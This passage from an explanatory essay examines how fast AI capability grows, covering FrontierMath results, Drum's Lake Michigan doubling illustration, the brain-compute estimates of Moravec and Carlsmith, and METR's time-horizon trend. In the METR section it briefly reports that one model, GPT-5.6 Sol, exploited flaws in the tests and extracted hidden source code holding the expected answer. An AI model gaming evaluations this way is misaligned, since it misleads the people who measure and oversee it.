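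The arithmetic from the chess example gives a rough estimate of the pace. At 5% the odds of solving a problem are 1 to 19, and at 97.6% they are 40 to 1, a 760-fold increase in 14 months. If the odds grew at a constant rate, they doubled about every six weeks, and the score took a little over nine months to go from 10% to 90%. The grandmaster's opponent takes 15 years to improve by the same amount. The estimate is imprecise because there are so few problems that one more wrong answer from GPT-6 Astra would have halved its odds.

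Changes to the test account for some of the rise. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as much text to work with on each problem. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports a larger revision in June 2026, which corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. On the original version, a model that correctly solved a flawed problem may have received no credit, so even a perfect mathematician might have scored well below 100%. The corrections probably explain part of the gap between 38% and 83%.

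Memorization is a less likely explanation for GPT-5.4 Pro's record. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original version, along with their solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back. With so few problems, the difference is not statistically significant, but memorization would have pushed it in the opposite direction.

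The rise is also steep because the problems are similar in difficulty. Epoch AI chose only exceptionally hard ones. If the set had ranged from school algebra to famous open questions, the same progress would have raised the score earlier and more gradually, just as tractors spread gradually because farms of different sizes adopted them at different times.

### When all or nothing is what matters

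A jump like this in an all-or-nothing score doesn't show that the models' underlying ability jumped. With partial credit for promising approaches, early models might have scored 40% instead of 5%, and the later rise would have looked gradual.

But the all-or-nothing result is sometimes the effect people care about. A proof with one false step doesn't prove the theorem, and a bank transfer to an account number with one wrong digit doesn't pay the bill. For such tasks, the exact score measures the effect itself, while partial credit measures only progress toward it. A rough cost estimate or a translation with one clumsy phrase still has most of the value of a perfect answer, so for those tasks exact matching exaggerates how abruptly the ability became useful. Telling which case applies requires knowing what a user can do with a nearly right answer, which can't be determined from the score alone.

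Most mathematical research is exacting work. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five AI systems ten problems and had 30 experts grade the solutions. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and an academic team's system built around it solved nine. A system based on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, solved none, and every answer it submitted had major errors. Yet in May, Epoch AI had found such open models only about four months behind the leading closed ones on general tests.

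A modest lag on a smooth measure can produce this result if the leading systems have passed the steep part of the response curve and the follower hasn't reached it. The follower may also be further behind in research mathematics than in other areas, which is how First Proof interprets the result. Its reviewers judged the Kimi K3 system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025, which suggests a lag closer to ten months. Both explanations could be true, and ten problems are too few to separate them.

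Passing one threshold doesn't mean the next one is close. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested AI models on 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. To succeed, a model had to prove or disprove a conjecture in a form that a computer could check, within a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra, which had an almost perfect score on Tier 4, scored 3%, and the other four models scored zero. The same ability is near the top of one response curve and near the bottom of another. How long it takes to climb the second curve depends on how fast the ability grows and how much harder the open problems are, and neither can be inferred from a score of 3%.

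## Computing power and the scale of the human brain

Nobody knows in advance how much ability an open mathematical problem requires. Computing speed is easier to measure, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. Some writers have therefore picked a level of it as the threshold for AI, namely the speed at which a computer matches the human brain. In 2013 the journalist Kevin Drum illustrated the idea with a lake, in a Mother Jones article called *Welcome, Robot Overlords. Please Don't Fire Us?*

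The forum post *Kevin Drum's Article about AI and Technology* reproduces the figures from Drum's illustration, in which Lake Michigan is empty in 1940 and someone pours in one fluid ounce of water. They add two ounces 18 months later, four ounces 18 months after that, and so on. By 1970 the lake contains 16,000 gallons, about as much as a suburban swimming pool. In 2000 there is at most a sheen on the bottom, and in 2010 a few inches of water here and there. The water is 40 feet deep by 2020, and the lake is full by 2025.

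The arithmetic is correct. Lake Michigan has a volume of about 4,900 cubic kilometers, or 1.7 × 10^17 fluid ounces, which a single ounce would reach after 57 doublings.

| Year | Average depth | Share of the lake |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | a millionth of a millimeter | 0.000000001% |
| 2000 | 1 millimeter | 0.001% |
| 2009 | 7 centimeters | 0.08% |
| 2012 | 29 centimeters | 0.3% |
| 2015 | 1.1 meters | 1.4% |
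| 2018 | 4.6 meters | 5% |
| 2021 | 18 meters | 22% |
| 2024 | 73 meters | 87% |
| mid-2025 | the lake overflows | |

The lake stays less than 1% full for 75 of the 85 years. In a companion post for Mother Jones, *Who Will Own Our Future Robot Overlords?* (2013), Drum connects the lake to what Kurzweil calls the back half of the chessboard. If each addition of water is one square, the lake overflows on the 58th square.

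Drum started in 1940 because the first programmable computer dates from about then, according to the British political website ConservativeHome. He chose Lake Michigan because its volume in fluid ounces roughly matches the brain's computing power in calculations per second. Wood (2013), in *Your Brain = Lake Michigan*, gives Drum's figure for the brain as 10 petaflops, or 10^16 operations a second, but the lake holds 17 times that many fluid ounces. That is only about four doublings, so a lake of the right size would have filled about six years earlier.

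An error in the doubling time matters more, because it is repeated in each of the 57 doublings. Drum took his 18 months from Moore's law, a rule of thumb named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore. People usually state that law as a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip every two years. At that pace, the lake would overflow in 2054.

### From a retina to a brain

A brain has no speed rating. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated one by taking a piece of the nervous system whose job computers could already do, and scaling up. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibers lead out of it, and each carries a signal about edges or movement in one small patch of the image. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement, and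 the retina processes about ten images a second. Matching it therefore takes

1,000,000 patches × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 1 billion instructions a second

or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second). The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina. If it does as much computing per cubic centimeter, matching a whole brain takes 100 million MIPS, which is 10^14 instructions a second.

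Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against chess. Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second when it beat Kasparov, and ordinary chess programs used about 16,000 instructions per position. So at chess, Deep Blue was equivalent to a computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but no independent evidence supports that fraction. If his estimate for the brain had been 3 billion MIPS, a thousandth might have seemed just as plausible.

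The step from the retina to the whole brain is the weakest part of the argument. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is highly specialized and that its volume is a poor basis for comparison. He wrote that the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Scaling by that ratio gives 1 million to 10 million MIPS, which would make Moravec's figure 10 to 100 times too large. Sandberg mistakenly concluded that it might be 10 to 100 times too small.

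Moravec replied that evolution can build one large neuron with the resources it would use for two small ones, so volume is a better guide to computing power than the number of cells. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that a cubic centimeter of brain does the same amount of computing as a cubic centimeter of retina.

### From a national project to a home computer

The 1998 figure was Moravec's third. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounts how his estimates and forecasts changed.

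| Period | Operations a second | Basis | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early to mid-1970s | 10^12 | switching operations in the brain | about ten years, for a few billion dollars |
| End of the 1970s | 10^12 | same | a supercomputer in about 20 years |
| 1980s | 10^13 | retina, scaled by number of neurons | a $10,000 computer by 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s | 10^14 | retina, scaled by volume | a $1,000 computer by about 2030 |

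Moravec (1978) made the first forecast in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*. He argued that the machines AI researchers used were 100,000 to a million times too slow, and that a ten-year effort on the scale of the Apollo program could close the gap by wiring a million chips together.

The date moved by more than four decades. The brain estimate rose 100-fold, or 6.6 doublings, which accounts for ten years at 18 months per doubling. The price Moravec had in mind fell from a few billion dollars to $1,000, a factor of a few million, or about 21 doublings, which accounts for more than 30 years. A forecast of when computers will match the brain therefore means little without a stated price for the computer.

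Moravec chose $1,000 because a machine that does a person's work makes economic sense only if it costs less than a person. The largest supercomputers in 1998 cost tens of millions of dollars and already ran at a few million MIPS, but he expected their owners to keep them for problems that people couldn't solve.

The forecast also depended on how fast computing power grew. In 1998 an AI or robotics program typically had about 500 MIPS available, 17.6 doublings short of 100 million MIPS. Moravec believed that computers had doubled in power every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months by the late 1990s. At those rates, they would reach 100 million MIPS in 2033, 2024 or 2015 respectively. His forecast for cheap machines, the 2020s, fits a doubling time of between 15 and 21 months.

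### Carlsmith's four methods

*How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is the most thorough attempt to estimate the brain's computing power. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. He measures computing power in FLOP/s, arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second, and treats one of Moravec's calculations as roughly one such operation. He asks how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can perform, given the right software.

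| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | signals passing between neurons | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional | Moravec's retina | 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Functional | neural-network models of the retina | 10^16 to 10^20 |
| Functional | image recognition compared with the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Limit | the brain's energy supply | at most 7 × 10^21 |
| Communication | data traffic in brains and computers | from below 10^14 to 3 × 10^17 |

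Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. He estimates that a synapse receives between 0.1 and 1 signals a second on average, or 10^13 to 10^15 signals a second across the whole brain. The simplest model uses one operation per signal, to add the signal's effect to the receiving neuron. Allowing 100 operations per signal leaves room for learning and for changes in a signal's effect over time. Computing when each of the brain's 100 billion neurons fires takes about as many operations again, and the total stays within 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

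Neurons signal less often than many earlier writers assumed, mainly because signaling uses so much energy. Carlsmith cites a calculation that if neurons in the cortex averaged 1.8 signals per second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. A second estimate in Sandberg's commentary multiplied 10^14 connections by 100 signals a second to get 10^16. Using Carlsmith's rate instead gives 10^13 to 10^14, close to Moravec's figure.

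Carlsmith finds Moravec's functional method incomplete because the retina does more than detect edges and movement. It also anticipates where a moving object will be, adapts to changes in light and suppresses vision while the eye jumps from one point to another. Neural networks that predict the retina's output in detail would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. However, these networks may be larger than necessary, and they do a different job, predicting the signals of individual cells. The result also depends heavily on whether one scales up from the retina to the brain by mass, neurons, synapses or energy use, which give factors from 1,000 to a million.

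The limit method starts from the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which is 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If each useful step in the brain erases at least one bit, and one arithmetic operation can stand in for each step, matching the brain takes no more than 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Both conditions are plausible but unproven, and Carlsmith doesn't consider the limit conclusive.

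Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's abilities, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 is required. These are personal judgments. He trained in philosophy rather than neuroscience, and he warns that the experts he spoke to may have leaned toward low figures.

He tests the mechanistic method on a V100, an AI chip from Nvidia, as if nobody knew how the chip worked. Counting one operation for each of its 20 billion transistors at every tick of its clock gives 2 × 10^19 operations a second. The chip actually performs about 10^14, so the method overshoots by a factor of 200,000. It could overshoot for brains too, or undershoot if a single neuron does much more than add up its inputs. One research group needed a large neural network to imitate a detailed model of a single cortical neuron, and scaling that network up to a whole brain gives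 10^21 FLOP/s.

### What doubling does to the uncertainty

Carlsmith's main range runs from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, a factor of 10,000. An estimate that wide would be useless for most purposes, but it is less bad for dating a crossing. As with Bartlett's extra bottles, a tenfold error shifts the date by only 3.3 doublings, or five years at 18 months per doubling, and the whole range spans 13.3 doublings, or 20 years. Even if matching the brain took 10^21 FLOP/s instead of 10^15, the crossing would come 20 doublings, or 30 years, later.

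This compression has limits. Carlsmith's review of earlier work includes an estimate that simulating the behavior of single molecules in the brain would take 10^43 FLOP/s. That is 93 doublings above his central figure, or 140 years at 18 months each, and chips would almost certainly stop improving at that pace long before then. The argument works only if a model of the brain can leave out most of its chemistry. Carlsmith has indirect evidence that it can, but no demonstration. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

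### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Drum uses the empty lake to explain why AI had produced so little by 1990, even though computers had been doubling in power since 1940. The Daily Beast's *The Robots Are Coming!* (2013) quotes a passage from his article saying that computers had gone from a trillionth of the brain's power to a thousandth, and that none of this had looked like progress toward AI. On this view, the power available to AI was growing all along, but from too low a level to matter.

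Moravec offers a different explanation in the 1998 paper, arguing that the power available to AI hardly grew between 1960 and 1990. Computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful, but AI researchers used the improvement to buy cheaper machines instead of faster ones.

| Period | Typical machine in AI research | Approximate price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 1960 | IBM 704 | that of a top supercomputer | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
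| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | a few million dollars | a good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $500,000 to $1 million | just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | about 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

In the 1950s, governments expected quick results from AI research and paid for the largest computers of the day. Funding shrank after the first programs disappointed them, and later the number of research groups grew faster than the money. Computing power per dollar rose exponentially, but dollars per researcher fell almost as fast, so the computing power available to each researcher stayed flat at about 1 MIPS. By Moravec's measure, that is a hundred-millionth of the power of a human brain and barely enough to match an insect's.

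Prices had little further to fall after 1990, and researchers began to get faster machines instead. A typical program had 30 MIPS available by 1994 and 500 by 1998, nearly nine doublings since 1990. Computers began to read text, recognize speech and steer vehicles across the country. Computer chess had advanced throughout the freeze because computer companies lent chess programmers their best machines for the publicity.

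The two explanations also differ on whether buying AI researchers a supercomputer in 1975 would have sped up progress. Drum's implies it would have made little difference, since even a supercomputer had far less computing power than a brain, while Moravec's implies it could have brought forward much of the progress of the 1990s.

### Whose computer sets the pace?

The economist Robin Hanson put this question to Moravec in the peer commentary. Hanson argued that if progress depends on the typical researcher's computer, funders could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and giving supercomputers to the rest. If progress depends on the most powerful computer that any researcher can use, he argued, Moravec should have shown that the power of that computer also stayed near 1 MIPS.

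On the second point, Moravec answered that the few fast machines in AI laboratories had been hard to use. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running a robot program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors, but never got more than about 40 MIPS from it. His desktop computer already gave him 20. This difficulty explains why faster hardware brought little progress, but it also weakens his case, because it shows that raw speed was useless without suitable software.

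On the first point, he worked out a simple model in which a thousand researchers begin with 100 MIPS each, the cost of computing halves every year, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS.

| Researchers kept | Computing power for each | Year of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | standard | 20 |
| 500 | 2 times standard | 19 |
| 125 | 8 times standard | 17 |
| 10 | about 100 times standard | 14 |

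Dismissing 99% of the field so that the rest have a hundred times the computing power each gains only six years, because a hundredfold increase is fewer than seven doublings. Even that gain depends on ten people making all the discoveries that a thousand would have made. Moravec doubted they could, since much research depends on luck and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets."

Hanson replied that the model lacked the most important relationship, between the number of researchers, their computing power and the rate of discovery. He noted that if extra researchers were always equally productive, the best plan would be to stop research immediately and hire millions of people the day the hardware became cheap enough.

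AI companies have since chosen something close to Moravec's last row, but with far more money. By outside estimates, training OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations, and training GPT-4, which finished in 2022, took about 2 × 10^25. That is six doublings in a little over two years, much faster than chips improve. Rising budgets were now multiplying the effect of better hardware, which falling budgets had earlier canceled out for 30 years.

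### Where the hardware stands in 2026

According to Carlsmith, a V100 chip cost about $10,000 in 2020 and performed about 10^14 FLOP/s, while the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku cost about $1 billion and performed 4 × 10^17. His central figure for the brain lay between the two, and by 2026 a single chip could match it. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, performs about 10^15 FLOP/s on the 16-bit numbers common in AI, and newer chips are faster.

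The largest clusters far exceed Carlsmith's main range. In 2024 the AI company xAI opened one with 100,000 H100s, which together perform about 10^20 FLOP/s. That is 100,000 times his central figure, 1,000 times the top of the range, and only 3.3 doublings below the 10^21 FLOP/s that he thought the brain was unlikely to exceed. Companies have built larger clusters since.

Moravec's forecast for cheap machines came true on time, at least for speed. In 2022 Nvidia began selling the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, for $1,599, or just under $900 in 1998 money. It performs about 8 × 10^13 operations a second on 32-bit numbers and more than 10^14 on shorter ones. The comparison somewhat overstates the card's performance, because it reaches that speed only when it can do thousands of similar calculations at once, while MIPS measured general-purpose machines.

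Memory is much further behind. Moravec also estimated that a brain stores about 100 million megabytes, at one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses. The card has 24,000 megabytes, which is too little by a factor of about 4,000, or 12 doublings. Carlsmith found a similar gap for the V100: matching the storage in the brain's synapses would take 3,000 to 30,000 of them. A computer can therefore exceed the brain on one measure and fall short by a factor of thousands on another, and the lake illustration gives no way to tell which measure matters.

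The fastest supercomputers crossed Carlsmith's range years ago. On the standard benchmark, the record passed 10^13 FLOP/s in 2002, 10^14 in 2005, 10^15 in 2008, 10^16 in 2011 and 10^17 in 2018. None of these dates stands out in the history of AI. The image-recognition result that set off the current boom came in 2012, from a network trained on two gaming cards with a combined speed of about 3 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

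So the crossing wasn't visible as an event. In *Prashant Kotak's Shortform*, Kotak did remark afterward that 2025 had passed and Lake Michigan had filled up, but he was recalling the illustration, not reporting a change that anyone had seen that year. One reason is that there was no single crossing. The record-holding supercomputer and the single chip reached the 10^15 level 14 years apart. The other is that a computer just above the level of a brain does the same things as one just below it, only faster, unless someone has written or trained software that uses the extra computing power.

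### Speed and software

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI and Moravec's adviser at Stanford, raised the software objection in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He wrote that existing ideas might not produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power. He also thought the computers of 1976 could reach it if someone programmed them well enough. He conceded that the shortest path to AI might include Moravec's million-fold increase in power.

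Moravec's best evidence on the other side is a list of what robot vision programs could do at different computing speeds. At 1 MIPS they could follow a white line, at 10 MIPS a patch of gray in a complex image, and at 100 MIPS a road. He expected 1,000 MIPS to be enough for a rough sense of three-dimensional space. He compared the situation to flight, where inventors made little progress until they had engines with enough power for their weight, and worked out the details of aerodynamics later.

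Hanson pointed out that such lists relied on vision, speech and chess, fields that many AI researchers had avoided because they needed so much computing. Other researchers had chosen problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew. Progress in the first group would naturally follow the hardware, but that doesn't show that progress in the second would too. Moravec answered that most human intelligence is unconscious and requires both enormous speed and enormous knowledge. He conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vast computing power.

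Machine learning has partly merged the two, because developers can now turn computing power and data into software by training a model. But training a model takes far more computation than running it. In Carlsmith's example, an image-recognition network uses about 10^10 operations to classify a picture, while training it took about 10^19, a billion times as many. Moravec had also expected training to need more computing power, with factory supercomputers 1,000 times as powerful as the robots they trained.

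Comparing training with the brain requires a total number of operations rather than a speed. A brain that performs 10^15 operations a second performs about 10^24 in its first 30 years. GPT-3's training used fewer operations than that and GPT-4's used about 20 times as many, so on this measure the crossing came between 2020 and 2022. But a newborn's brain already has a structure that evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce. If developers had to repeat that process as well, they would need far more computation. One estimate for the evolution of the human brain is 10^43 operations, which is 63 doublings more than a 30-year life, while the uncertainty about the computation needed to run a brain spans 13 doublings.

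Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used his work in a 2020 forecast of when developers could afford to train such systems. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay on the dispute that followed, Cotra put the chance of "transformative AI" at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach and expected AI sooner. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he argues that brains and programs use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs doesn't help much in estimating how much the other needs. For instance, a brain does a huge number of slow operations in parallel, while a computer might do fewer in sequence. The brain also runs on 20 watts, but nobody would use the release date of a 20-watt computer to predict when human-level AI will arrive.

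The objection is strong against forecasts of a date but weaker against Carlsmith's claim. He compares his task to estimating how many bricks a new bridge needs by looking at an old one. If the old bridge contains 100,000 bricks, that number is enough, though a better design might use far fewer. Someone could know this number and still not know how to build a bridge. Similarly, his estimate suggests that computing speed alone is no longer an obstacle to human-level AI, but he says explicitly that this doesn't mean such AI will come soon.

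Better program design has greatly reduced the computation needed to play chess well. In 2009 a program called Pocket Fritz 4, running on a mobile phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with a grandmaster-level performance. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, compared with Deep Blue's 200 million. Chess programmers achieved this 10,000-fold reduction within 12 years. It equals about 13 doublings of computing power, the same as the gap between the low and high ends of Carlsmith's range.

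## Is AI capability growing exponentially, and will it continue?

Better programs can replace many doublings of computing power, so hardware alone is a poor guide to what AI can do. Researchers also measure performance directly. The best-known measure, from the nonprofit METR, is the length of the software tasks a model can complete, judged by how long the tasks take a person. That length has doubled every few months.

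Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that engineers and businesspeople constantly repost METR's chart, often to suggest that AI will soon replace much office work. But The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can displace, and that its tasks cover only programming and AI research.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

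METR first needs to know how long each task takes a human. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR obtained these times for 228 tasks, such as writing a function or training a classifier. Professional software engineers made timed attempts at each task, usually about four per task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. For the 29% of tasks with too few valid attempts, it used an expert's estimate instead.

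Each AI model then attempts the tasks, and a program scores every attempt as a success or a failure. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the next step is to fit a curve for each model. If a task takes people a time t and the model's horizon is H, the curve is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

This is the formula for a drug's effect again, with the horizon in place of the dose. The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

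The same curve gives the horizon at other success rates. At 80%, (t/H)^β must equal 1/4, so the horizon shrinks to H × (1/4)^(1/β), the formula in a technical note by METR (2026). *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which implies a β of about 0.8. On that curve, GPT-5 completes 94% of five-minute tasks, 26% of eight-hour tasks and 9% of forty-hour tasks. The 50% horizon is therefore the midpoint of a gradual decline in success as tasks get longer. If β stayed at 0.8, the horizon would have to double nearly eight times for the success rate on tasks of a given length to rise from 10% to 90%.

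Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian stress that METR does not use the release dates to calculate the horizons. The exponential trend is therefore an empirical result rather than a consequence of the method.

### From one hour to 27

METR's 2025 paper put the doubling time at about seven months since 2019. Growth has since been faster. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

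| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Doublings above one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | 2.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | about 1 hour | 5.9 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 6.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 7.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 9.5 |
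| Best public models, on new tasks | by November 2026 | up to 27 hours | 10.7 |

The rise from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 is 4.8 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. At 3.6 months per doubling, the figure would have reached 47 hours. The one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks, so METR's fitted doubling time is better evidence of the pace than this calculation.

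In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its test set from 170 tasks to 228 because the tasks were becoming too easy for the models. It also raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The larger set was soon nearly too easy as well. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports that the 95% confidence interval around the 12-hour estimate of Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly all the tasks.

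Other problems affect individual horizons more than the trend. Until March 2026, a bug in METR's software made the fitted curves too shallow and tended to raise the 50% horizons of the strongest models. In June, METR (2026) found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated cheating. The model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

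*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A plausible systematic error in those times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which is about 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months at the current pace. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave the hardest tasks to the best engineers, which would make the human times for those tasks too short and bias the estimated doubling time.

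### Judgment and real work

The 27-hour figure applies to tasks whose answers a computer can check. Developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers, which is much harder when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good. METR's update therefore included some tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

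There are signs of progress even here. METR described Claude Opus 5.5's work on evaluation design as "borderline above the bar," whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it. But as *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) notes, METR itself says that most human times for the new tasks are estimates and that there are too few judgment tasks to support a trend.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's models do worse on work its own employees hand to AI agents than on METR's tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives a success rate of 46% for research tasks of two to four hours. That puts the 50% horizon for such work at roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's highest figure, if the two sets of human completion times are comparable. A ninefold gap is 3.2 doublings, or just under a year of progress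 at METR's pace.

At 80% success the gap looks larger. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the investor and writer Ramez Naam (2026) calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 times those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times those in Google's, or about five doublings. Naam produced the extrapolated figures by converting another index of AI capability into time horizons, so they aren't METR's own measurements. He also argues that the gap is growing, which would mean that horizons for real work take longer to double. A constant gap would only delay the date at which real work reaches a given level. However, employees probably give harder assignments to better models, which would hold down the measured success rate even as the models improved.

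### An axis without a unit

It isn't clear that hours are a unit of capability. In *General capability*, Gregory Lewis (2026) argues that nobody has a scale for AI on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree on a thermometer represents the same change in temperature. Without such a scale, it makes little sense to ask whether capability is growing linearly or exponentially.

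The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, shows why this matters. Epoch AI calculates it from many benchmarks, and on its chart, leading models rise in roughly a straight line. The index uses a formula of the form

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is a model's capability, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and a sets how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. METR's formula can be rewritten in exactly this form, with the logarithm of the horizon as C and the logarithm of the human time as D. If the two measures track each other, then a straight line on Epoch AI's chart and an exponential on METR's describe the same progress. The last column of the table of horizons is such an index. It goes from 2 to 10.7 while the horizon goes from 4 minutes to 27 hours.

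Lewis suggests that the exponential may come from how long tasks take people rather than from how AI improves. The time a person needs tends to multiply as problems get harder. A crossword solver might take five seconds over an easy clue and an hour over the hardest one, but few would call the second clue 720 times as hard. If human times grow exponentially with difficulty, AI models that handle steadily harder problems will have an exponentially growing time horizon.

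Treating hours as capability also has odd consequences. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of five hours, and Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later, had one of twelve. By this measure, AI progressed more in those ten weeks than in its entire earlier history. The same is true of any quantity that more than doubles, so the result shows only that hours don't match most people's idea of capability. Hours may still be the better measure for some purposes. Employers pay for labor by the hour, and an AI that can do a two-day job may be worth about twice as much to them as one that can do a one-day job.

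Doublings of the time horizon may not all be equally difficult. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's tasks was for AI and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder than 2-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizon has grown exponentially.

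### Claims that survive a change of axis

Suppose f is any rule for relabeling the vertical axis that keeps higher values higher. For a quantity N and a level L,

N(t) ≥ L exactly when f(N(t)) ≥ f(L)

A quantity crosses a given level on the same date whichever axis we plot it on. If a model first completes half of a set of eight-hour tasks in a certain month, changing the axis changes neither that month nor the order of the models on the test.

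Statements about how many times better one model is than another don't hold up, because the ratio depends on the scale used. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses a doubling time of seven months to conclude that within six years AI systems will be "over 1000 times as capable." Six years contain 10.3 such doublings, so time horizons would indeed grow about 1,250-fold. On an index that rises by one point per doubling, the same progress is a gain of 10.3 points. Neither figure measures how much more capable the systems would be.

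An uneven scale can also make steady progress appear to accelerate. A 2026 post called *METR Time Horizons* reports that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year afterward, and that the ECI began rising about twice as fast at around the same time. The two measures agree, but the choice of tests could have contributed to both speedups. Lewis points out that METR's tests combine a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones. If the longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress would appear to speed up when models moved from the first set to the second. A wave of new reasoning benchmarks could have had a similar effect on the ECI. Lewis offers this as a possible explanation and hasn't shown that it accounts for the whole change.

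In late 2026, OpenAI's data on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, broke from its earlier trend, while the ECI and METR's index did not. Someone who followed only perplexity would therefore have concluded that progress had changed pace. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation for the discrepancy, which is that models differ in how well they use a longer output.

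The choice of axis also affects forecasts, because a forecaster has to decide which line to extend. If the horizon keeps growing by 1.3 hours a month, its average between March 2025 and November 2026, it will take nine more years to get from 27 hours to 167, about a month of work. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will take nine and a half months. Doubling fits the record much better than fixed steps, but no record can show that the doubling will continue.

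### What a logistic curve looks like from below

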